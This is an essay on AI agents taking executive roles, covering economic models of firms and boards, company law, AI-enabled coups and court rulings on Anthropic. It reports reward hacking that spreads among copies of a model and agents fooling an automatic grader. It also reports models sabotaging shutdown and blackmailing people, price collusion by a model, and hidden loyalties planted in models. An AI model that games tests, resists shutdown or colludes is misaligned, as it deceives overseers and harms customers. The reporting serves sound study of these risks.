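The economist Luis Garicano's knowledge hierarchy model (2000) helps explain which jobs AI agents would take over first. In this model, less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) extends the model to AI.

Each worker meets one problem, and all difficulties from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Someone with knowledge of 0.8 can solve any problem up to a difficulty of 0.8, which is 80% of them. A worker who is stuck asks a "solver", and each request takes a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. A solver can therefore support n workers with knowledge z, where

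h × n × (1 − z) = 1

If h is 0.25 and the workers have knowledge of 0.8, one solver can support 20 of them. They solve 16 of their 20 problems and pass on four. A solver with knowledge of 0.95 solves three of the four, so the team solves 19.

Now suppose the firm can also rent AI agents with knowledge of 0.9:

| Solver | Workers | Number of workers | Solved by workers alone | Solved with the solver's help |
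|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (0.95) | People (0.8) | 20 | 16 | 19 |
| Person (0.95) | AI agents (0.9) | 40 | 36 | 38 |
| AI agent (0.9) | People (0.5) | 8 | 4 | 7.2 |
| AI agent (0.9) | AI agents (0.9) | 40 | 36 | 36 |

The last row applies directly to Patel's company. An AI solver can't answer a question that an identical AI worker couldn't, so Ide and Talamàs conclude that no firm would use the same AI in both roles. A copy at the top of a firm full of copies is useful only if it has information or computing power that the others lack, and Patel assumes it would have both.

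In this model, who gains from AI depends on the AI's level of knowledge. If it only matches that of today's workers, AI takes over routine work, and the most knowledgeable people gain because they can direct large teams of agents cheaply. If it matches that of today's solvers, some solvers have to go back to routine work, while the least knowledgeable people gain a cheap source of help. People whose knowledge is close to the AI's lose in both cases.

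On this account, the most capable executives gain from AI as long as there are problems only they can solve, but lose once AI can solve every problem. Ide and Talamàs also find that an AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable people most, but that total output is higher when AI can also work independently.

The model assumes that workers know when they are stuck. In the second row of the table, 40 agents meet four problems they can't solve, and the human solver solves two of them. If the agents recognise only half of their hard problems, the solver sees two and solves one. The team then solves 37 problems instead of 38, and the firm acts on two wrong answers that it believes are right, one of which, in an executive's job, could be a decision to take over another company.

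### Whether copies share one aim

Patel claims that a firm run by copies would have no principal-agent problem, meaning that every employee would pursue only the company's profit. Hadfield and Koh (2025) are more cautious in *An Economy of AI Agents*. They write that developers may be able to design agents that never shirk, but can't yet be sure what goals those agents are pursuing.

Experiments with teams of agents partly test the claim. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed the agents to report such faults and not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected. Most of the 20,111 agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

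When these copies worked alone, 7% of them cheated. When they could see a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they saw only honest work. The copies had the same training and rules, so the difference must have come from what they had seen of each other's work.

Copies can all start working against the company together, though Patel may be right that they would rarely work against one another. Suppose one copy that manages a sales region records next year's orders early, and the accounting system accepts them. Thousands of other copies could see this in the shared records and do the same. If the managers were different humans, some might also cheat, but probably not nearly all of them.

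Rejected cheats still influenced other agents. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. Among agents who had been warned, 20% cheated when nothing in the records showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the records showed that it had.

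Agents carried the habit to new work through memory. On a second problem with no teammates' work in view, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A company could therefore limit the spread of cheating by starting each task with a fresh copy, but an agent in an executive role has to remember past decisions.

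Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. A Google DeepMind study suggests that cheating can spread without a planted cheat. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one of them found a way to fool the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the trick had spread through their shared library, and the agents had used it to get credit for the other 34.

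Not all AI agents behave this way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a company would have to test the particular model it planned to use, both alone and in a team.

Even honest copies tend to make the same mistakes, as Hadfield and Koh point out, so their errors don't cancel out the way different people's can. In the earlier example of 100 projects, a second executive with independent judgement cut the number of bad projects approved from ten to two. If the second executive is a copy that judges every project the same way, the firm still approves all ten bad ones.

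### What AI advice does to a board's oversight

A chief executive who keeps the job but takes advice from AI creates a different problem. Top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025, according to a survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026). The paper models how executives' use of AI affects the board, which advises the chief executive and decides whether to dismiss them.

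In the model, a chief executive sometimes finds a deal too hard to assess. The board could help, but asking for help reveals that the chief executive may not be very able. AI gives worse advice than the board but keeps the secret. The chief executive will ask the board only if

a × w + (1 − π) × B ≥ κ × w + B

Here *a* is the chance that the board's advice works, *κ* (kappa) is the chance that the AI's advice works, *w* is the bonus for success, and *B* is the value to the chief executive of keeping the job. *π* is the chance that the board dismisses a chief executive who asks for help, and it also measures how strictly the board monitors.

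Suppose the board's advice works 60% of the time, the chief executive's bonus is $4 million and the job is worth $4.8 million, the same proportions as in one of Ferreira and Li's illustrations. Without AI, the chief executive will ask for help if doing so carries no more than a 50% risk of dismissal. At 50%, asking and hiding the problem are both worth $4.8 million. If an AI adviser is right 20% of the time, hiding the problem becomes worth $5.6 million, so a chief executive facing a 50% risk stops asking.

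Shareholders respond by choosing a friendlier board. Under the terms that are best for shareholders, the risk of dismissal falls to 28% and the bonus to $3.3 million, and the chief executive asks the board for help again. The AI's availability therefore leads the company to keep some chief executives it should replace, even though they don't use the AI as a substitute for the board. Chief executives gain nothing overall because lower pay offsets their greater security.

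AI can also make the chief executive better at assessing deals. Ferreira and Li predict from theory that this raises the company's value but weakens monitoring. Giving the board AI as well reverses the weakening only if it improves the board's advice much more than it helps the chief executive. These predictions depend on the board still giving better advice than AI.

Ferreira and Li assume that the chief executive's job can't be automated, but their condition suggests one advantage of automating it. If an AI executive placed no value on keeping the job, B would be zero, and it would lose nothing by taking every hard problem to a strict board. However, Hadfield and Koh describe tests in 2025 in which one model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down and another tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down, so a board can't assume that B is zero for an AI executive.

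### Who can hold the office, and who is liable

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where the *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. It does not explicitly require this of officers, including chief executives. But the law provides for officers to resign and to sign documents for the company, and software has no legal identity with which to do either. A board could still let an AI agent make a chief executive's decisions, because the law requires only that the company be managed "by or under the direction of" the board.

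The directors would remain responsible for that choice. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on an expert "person" whom the company chose with reasonable care. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) discusses how this protection should apply to directors who rely on algorithms. Directors are probably safer if a human officer checks and presents the agent's reports, since the law clearly covers reliance on an officer.

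Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires at least one of a company's directors to be a natural person. The others can be any legal person, including another company, according to the Act's official notes. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, but it is still not in force, according to the law firm Burness Paull's *Appointing and resigning company directors*. An AI agent can't be a director because it isn't a legal person. But a company that follows an AI agent's decisions could be a director, as long as a human also sits on the board.

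British law also holds people liable if they act as directors without a valid appointment, or if the real directors usually follow their instructions, which makes them "shadow directors". Someone harmed by an AI executive's decision would therefore have to pursue the company, its human directors or possibly whoever controlled the agent.

In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) argues that American states should let companies appoint AI directors, and that the usual reasons for requiring human directors fail. Any such reform would have to settle who pays for mistakes. Hadfield and Koh consider two answers. A registered person or company could be accountable for everything an agent does, but courts seldom hold people liable for actions that those people could not foresee or prevent. Alternatively, the law could make the agent a legal person with its own assets, but an agent with $1 million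 that caused $50 million of damage could pay its victims only a small fraction of their losses.

### Advice, delegation and replacement

A company can give AI a role in executive decisions without giving it the whole job:

| Arrangement | What the AI agent does | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests and criticises, while a person decides | A person who can tell good suggestions from bad ones and is still open with the board |
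| Partial delegation | Makes routine decisions and passes on the exceptions | An agent that recognises what it can't solve |
| Full replacement | Makes all the chief executive's decisions under a human board | An agent that does every part of the job adequately, and a board able to check it |

Advising is the easiest role to justify for an AI agent, because a person can reject a bad suggestion and the agent doesn't have to motivate staff or win over customers. Its advice helps most when the person and the AI make different mistakes.

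Under partial delegation, either the human or the AI agent can make the final decision. For decisions that have one right answer, Hadfield and Koh describe a rule that compares each party's chance of correcting an error, divided by its chance of introducing a new one. Whoever has the higher ratio should go last. Suppose a human manager corrects 50% of errors and makes 5% of correct decisions wrong, a ratio of 10, while an AI agent corrects 80% of errors and makes 20% of correct decisions wrong, a ratio of 4. Then 14% of final decisions are wrong if the manager goes last, compared with 20% if the agent does. If the agent still corrected 80% of errors but made only 5% of correct decisions wrong, its ratio would be 16 and it should go last.

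Few executive decisions have a known right answer, so a company can estimate these ratios much more easily for stock orders or refunds than for mergers. This is a good reason to delegate frequent, measurable decisions first, even if an agent might be very good at strategy.

Full replacement requires much more, because the company suffers the harm of an absent executive in every part of the job that the agent does badly. It is also the hardest arrangement for the board to oversee. Anthropic observes that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, but a board that meets every two months can't review thousands of decisions a day.

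A company can also drift from one of the three arrangements to another without anyone deciding to change. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automated companies on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who still hold the posts the law reserves for humans but rely on AI for much or all of their work. A chief executive who approves every AI recommendation without reading it has already handed over the job but remains liable for the results.

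A company with many similar branches could test an AI manager before risking the whole firm. It could randomly choose which branches the agent runs, leave the others with their human managers, and compare profits, staff departures and customer complaints over several years. If it also included some branches where the manager's post was temporarily vacant, it could estimate how the agent compares with no manager as well as with a human one. A company has only one chief executive, so it cannot run this experiment on the top job, and evidence about that job will probably remain much weaker than evidence about the jobs below it.

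## Who gains power if AI agents take executive roles

If an AI agent takes over a chief executive's decisions, that executive's power may pass to someone other than the agent. Suppose an agent runs a chain of 500 pharmacies. The board's chair sets its goals. The shareholders elect the board and receive the profit. The company that supplies the model decides what the model will refuse to do and can change its behaviour with an update. The agent makes thousands of decisions a day, most of which nobody reviews.

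| Holder | What they would control | What could limit them |
|---|---|---|
| The person who directs the agent | Its goals, its access to money and records, and when to overrule it | The board, the law, and whatever the model refuses to do |
| The owners | Who sits on the board and where the profit goes | The law, and the difficulty of acting together if there are many of them |
| The supplier | How the model behaves, what it costs and whether it stays available | Rival suppliers, contracts and regulators |
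| The AI system | Whatever it decides without anyone checking | Audits, spending limits and the ability to shut it down |

One person can hold several of these positions. A founder with most of the shares could both own the company and direct the agent, and the head of an AI company could both direct the agent and supply it. Small shareholders would gain little control but might gain income if, as Hadshar expects in *Extreme power concentration*, automation moves money from workers to the owners of capital.

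An AI system would hold power of its own if it pursued aims nobody had given it and people could not detect or stop this. It could also gain some influence without such aims. For example, the chair of the pharmacy chain can overrule any decision, but relies mostly on the agent's reports to know which ones need overruling.

### Orders that staff refuse

The main reason to expect these changes to matter is an argument about staff:

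1. Human executives have limited effects partly because staff interpret, delay and sometimes refuse their orders.
2. AI subordinates would do less of this.
3. Other limits on executives would not tighten enough to make up for it.
4. The same office would therefore have more effect, good or bad, than past data show.

In the earlier model of discretion, this means a larger θ. If everything else contributed a variance of 25, and θ doubled from 2 to 4 percentage points of ROA because AI staff carried out every order, the CEO effect would rise from 14% (4 ÷ 29) to 39% (16 ÷ 41). Nobody has measured how many orders staff block, so these figures only show how sensitive the CEO effect could be to staff compliance.

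There is reasonable evidence that colleagues and staff limit how much leaders steer outcomes. American companies' results varied more when chief executives had more power over their colleagues. Staff also limit leaders when they accept orders but don't carry them out, which is how Jones and Olken explain why leaders had no clear effect in the poorest countries. AI staff could weaken both limits.

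Removing these limits could make results more variable without making them worse on average, as in the earlier example of a second executive. The danger comes from orders that people refuse on moral grounds, such as an instruction to hide a drug's side effects from a regulator.

The second premise is less certain. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, defends it in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He says political leaders who try to escape the limits on their power need many helpers, and so need a justification those helpers can support. AI systems could follow such a leader's instructions "with far fewer qualms".

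Existing models refuse some orders. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form in Andon Labs' trial. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026), restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Whether AI staff obey therefore depends on how they were trained.

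Copies of a model are likely to obey or refuse together. Suppose an improper order needs the help of ten managers, each of whom has a 10% chance of refusing. If they are people who decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If they are copies of one model and all respond the same way, the chance is 90%. The model would have to refuse such orders about 65% of the time to block them as often as the ten people would.

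If an AI agent refuses an improper order, the person who gave it can reword it and try a fresh copy of the agent. A human manager remembers the order and may tell a regulator or a journalist. A company could recreate some of this protection by storing records of all instructions where the people who give them can't delete them.

The third premise is the weakest for ordinary companies. Customers, rivals, lenders, courts and the board would still be there, and they could use AI too. If the pharmacy chain's agent set foolish prices, a competitor's agent might notice within hours and win the chain's customers. The board could have a different model read every decision and flag the strange ones.

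These checks don't fully replace staff who object. Competition discourages a company from wasting money, but it may reward harmful, profitable actions that staff would have resisted. Courts usually act after the harm, and a lawsuit can take months or years. The argument is therefore strongest where the other checks are already weak, as in a founder-controlled monopoly or a government.

### Whether decisions move to headquarters

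AI could also change which people in an organisation make decisions. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could not run an economy well, because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people and much of it was hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what happens if AI can collect and use that knowledge.

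The model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. No contract can cover every situation, so whoever owns a café decides what the contract leaves open. Ownership also affects effort. A manager has more reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes if she owns her café, because she could then still profit from that knowledge after falling out with headquarters.

Central ownership has the opposite advantage, because headquarters can make the cafés' decisions fit together. It is sure to produce more value overall if

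λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ (lambda) is the factor by which the value of extra effort rises when headquarters directs both cafés together. α (alpha) is the share of her effort's value that a manager could still get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, λ must be above 1.6, so coordination must raise the value of effort by more than 60%. The 3 comes from the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, which gives three times as much weight to what a manager could earn alone as to what she and headquarters could earn without the other manager.

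This condition applies only if headquarters can obtain the local knowledge. If only the manager can know what her customers like, headquarters can't use her café without her. Headquarters' ownership would then weaken her incentive without improving coordination, so she should own the café herself. AI could change this by extracting the knowledge from sales records, conversations and video.

Headquarters must also be able to process what it learns. With N cafés, of which headquarters can handle K, the condition becomes

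λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.2, central control is worthwhile only if λ, the gain from coordination, exceeds about 2.5 when headquarters can handle five cafés, or about 1.2 when it can handle all ten. An AI system that raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, therefore makes central control worthwhile at a much lower λ.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Computers have already reduced local managers' freedom in some firms. In the 1980s the headquarters of the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell stores when to mix dough, bake and give away samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided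 what each store would stock.

The share of American retail sales held by the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence that decisions have moved to headquarters, because large chains can grow for other reasons and can still leave decisions to their branches. Branch managers can also matter after decisions move to headquarters. Metcalfe and colleagues found large differences between store managers at two retailers whose head offices already chose the prices and products.

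Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions may stay local, because AI systems can do badly in rare situations with little data and people may insist on a human judge or pilot. But they expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well decentralize decisions. He points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to pass on, such as how to market a product or manage suppliers, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. If AI gave café owners headquarters' knowledge, they might no longer need the chain. One person with AI could also do work that once took whole departments. AI may spread quickly, since 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

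Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that headquarters' knowledge could move outwards, but argue that headquarters still has the advantage when coordination matters a lot. They and Goldfarb disagree mainly about whether coordination requires a common owner. Goldfarb's counterexamples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, where millions of small sellers share tools for payments and delivery but make their own business decisions. However, sellers who depend on a platform have to accept its fees and rules, so the company that runs it gains some of the power.

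The speed at which AI has spread only partly supports Goldfarb, because the most capable models may not spread as widely as ordinary ones. AI companies use new models internally for months before the public can. Both sides could also be right about different things. Both discuss a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that there will be billion-dollar companies with one employee. An economy full of these companies would have many more independent firms, but one person would direct everything in each.

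### Loyal AI workforces and gradual concentration

Replacing people who can refuse orders with AI matters most when the person giving the orders controls a state. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group take power even in an established democracy. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaced them with personally loyal AI systems would no longer need their consent.

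They also worry that someone could give a model a hidden loyalty that tests don't detect, or that a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves. All three dangers depend on AI far more capable than early 2025 systems, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it.

In one of their scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will then obey orders that are unethical but legal, possibly including an order to make the next model secretly loyal to the chief executive, even if nobody was planning to seize power when the company chose the system.

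Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several kinds of safeguard:

- Developers should train models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties.
- Independent auditors should examine models and their training data, and security should hold even against the developer's own senior executives.
- Armies should buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup.
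- Developers should tell outsiders what their models can do, and share access to them with several independent bodies.

They admit that these rules would be hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, for example, the authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A powerful leader could also remove many of the safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. This is plausible, but the whole case depends on scenarios and historical comparisons, since nobody can test it experimentally.

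Power could also concentrate gradually, without a coup. In a separate essay on power concentration, Hadshar explains that a large undertaking now needs a large workforce, and its leaders have to persuade those people that the work is at least acceptable. Amazon, for example, needs about 1.5 million people. If a small group could do as much with AI, it would need to persuade far fewer people.

Wealth could then turn into political power. Governments now have a financial reason to keep their citizens healthy and productive, because citizens pay taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care about voters and more reason to please the companies. People might also find it harder to notice or resist the change if they relied on AI advisers that favoured the companies that built them. Hadshar recommends many of the same safeguards as the coup report,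 along with protecting whistleblowers better and building data centres in democracies other than the United States.

Hadshar also discusses several objections. AI may turn out less powerful than expected, or competition may keep any one developer from getting far ahead. Voters, journalists and existing politicians would fight to keep their influence. Someone who doubted an AI workforce's loyalty might not dare to use it. Concentrated power might also reduce other dangers, since a developer without competitors would feel less pressure to neglect safety.

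No company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income, so a company would have to grow enormously before it could dominate the world economy. Smaller shifts in power, such as a few companies gaining influence over one government, would require much less growth.

A harder objection to answer is that efforts to prevent concentration of power could backfire. Giving officials more control over AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official to do so. Hadshar accepts this and favours measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits and openness about what AI systems can do.

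### One model at the head of many firms

Thousands of firms could stay independent while many of them rented the same AI executive. The CEO effect among those firms might then fall to almost zero, even if the AI made every important decision, because they would all have the same executive.

Firms that used the same AI model as an executive would also share its mistakes. Suppose 100 firms each have a 5% chance of making a disastrous decision in a given year. If their executives make mistakes independently, about five firms make such a decision each year, and rarely more than ten. If all 100 use a model that makes the same mistake everywhere, usually none of them does, but about once in 20 years they all do. The average is five a year in both cases, but in the second case owning shares in all 100 firms doesn't protect an investor, and customers of a failed firm can't turn to a healthy competitor.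 Real firms would give the model different information, so their mistakes would be only partly shared.

Prices are another concern. Suppose two pharmacies across the street from each other sell the same medicine:

| Prices charged | First pharmacy's daily profit | Second pharmacy's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $12 | $100 | $100 |
| First charges $9, second $12 | $140 | $20 |
| First charges $12, second $9 | $20 | $140 |
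| Both charge $9 | $60 | $60 |

Suppose two competing pharmacies can each charge $9 or $12 for a product. Each earns more by charging $9, whatever the other charges, so competition normally gives customers the lower price. The owners could both earn more by agreeing on $12, but such agreements are illegal. If two copies of one AI model set the prices, they might reach $12 without an agreement. Each may expect the other to reason the same way, conclude that they will choose the same price, and so choose $12. A regulator might be unable to prosecute this, because competition law mostly targets agreements.

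In Andon Labs' vending-machine games, Claude Opus 5 was willing to collude on prices and Opus 5.5 was not. The agents could make proposals to one another, so the results are weaker evidence about copies that can't communicate. But they show that two models from the same supplier can behave very differently. If most shops in a town used one supplier's model, the supplier's training decisions could affect what everyone there pays.

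A supplier could also benefit from a bias too small for any customer to notice. Suppose 10,000 firms each spend $1 million a year on software, and their AI executives shift 1% of it to products made by the supplier. Each firm redirects only $10,000, but the supplier gains $100 million in sales. As Goldfarb argues, competition between models would limit this kind of power, because customers could leave. But they would first have to detect the bias, perhaps by giving the same purchasing decisions to a rival's model.

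### The Anthropic rulings

In 2026 two American courts considered how much a customer should fear an AI supplier's influence over the model it supplies. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax those terms for the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon). The department then excluded Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. It relied on a 2018 law about "supply chain risk", which includes the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt how it works.

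The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation already under way, which left the department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary and allowed by the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority left the president and the secretary of war to weigh the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

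A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in California had reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different rule. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model" (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). She also barred the administration from enforcing measures meant to cut Anthropic off from the federal government (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*).

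The two courts disagreed about the government's motive and about whether it had good reason to expect interference. Both conclusions are compatible with a supplier being able to shape what its model will do. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last, since Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

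The government also argued that Anthropic might withdraw its model at any time because of the company's views. But while the government was arguing this in May, it was looking for a way to use Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A supplier whose model is much better than its rivals' can therefore have considerable bargaining power, even over a customer that distrusts it.

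The restrictions that worried the Pentagon resemble the safeguards that Forethought recommends. Its researchers want suppliers to limit what governments may do with their models, and argue that a government can't change those terms on its own. The Pentagon didn't have to change Anthropic's terms, because it could exclude the company and buy from someone else. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. One supplier's limits may therefore restrain a customer only if rival suppliers insist on similar ones. Buying from several suppliers protects the customer against hidden influence by any one of them, but it also lets the customer choose whichever model refuses least.

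A company that wants an AI executive faces a smaller version of this problem. It could avoid depending on a supplier by running a model with publicly available weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) on its own computers. The supplier then couldn't change or withdraw the model. But the person directing the agent could have it retrained to stop refusing orders, and would gain much of the power the supplier lost.
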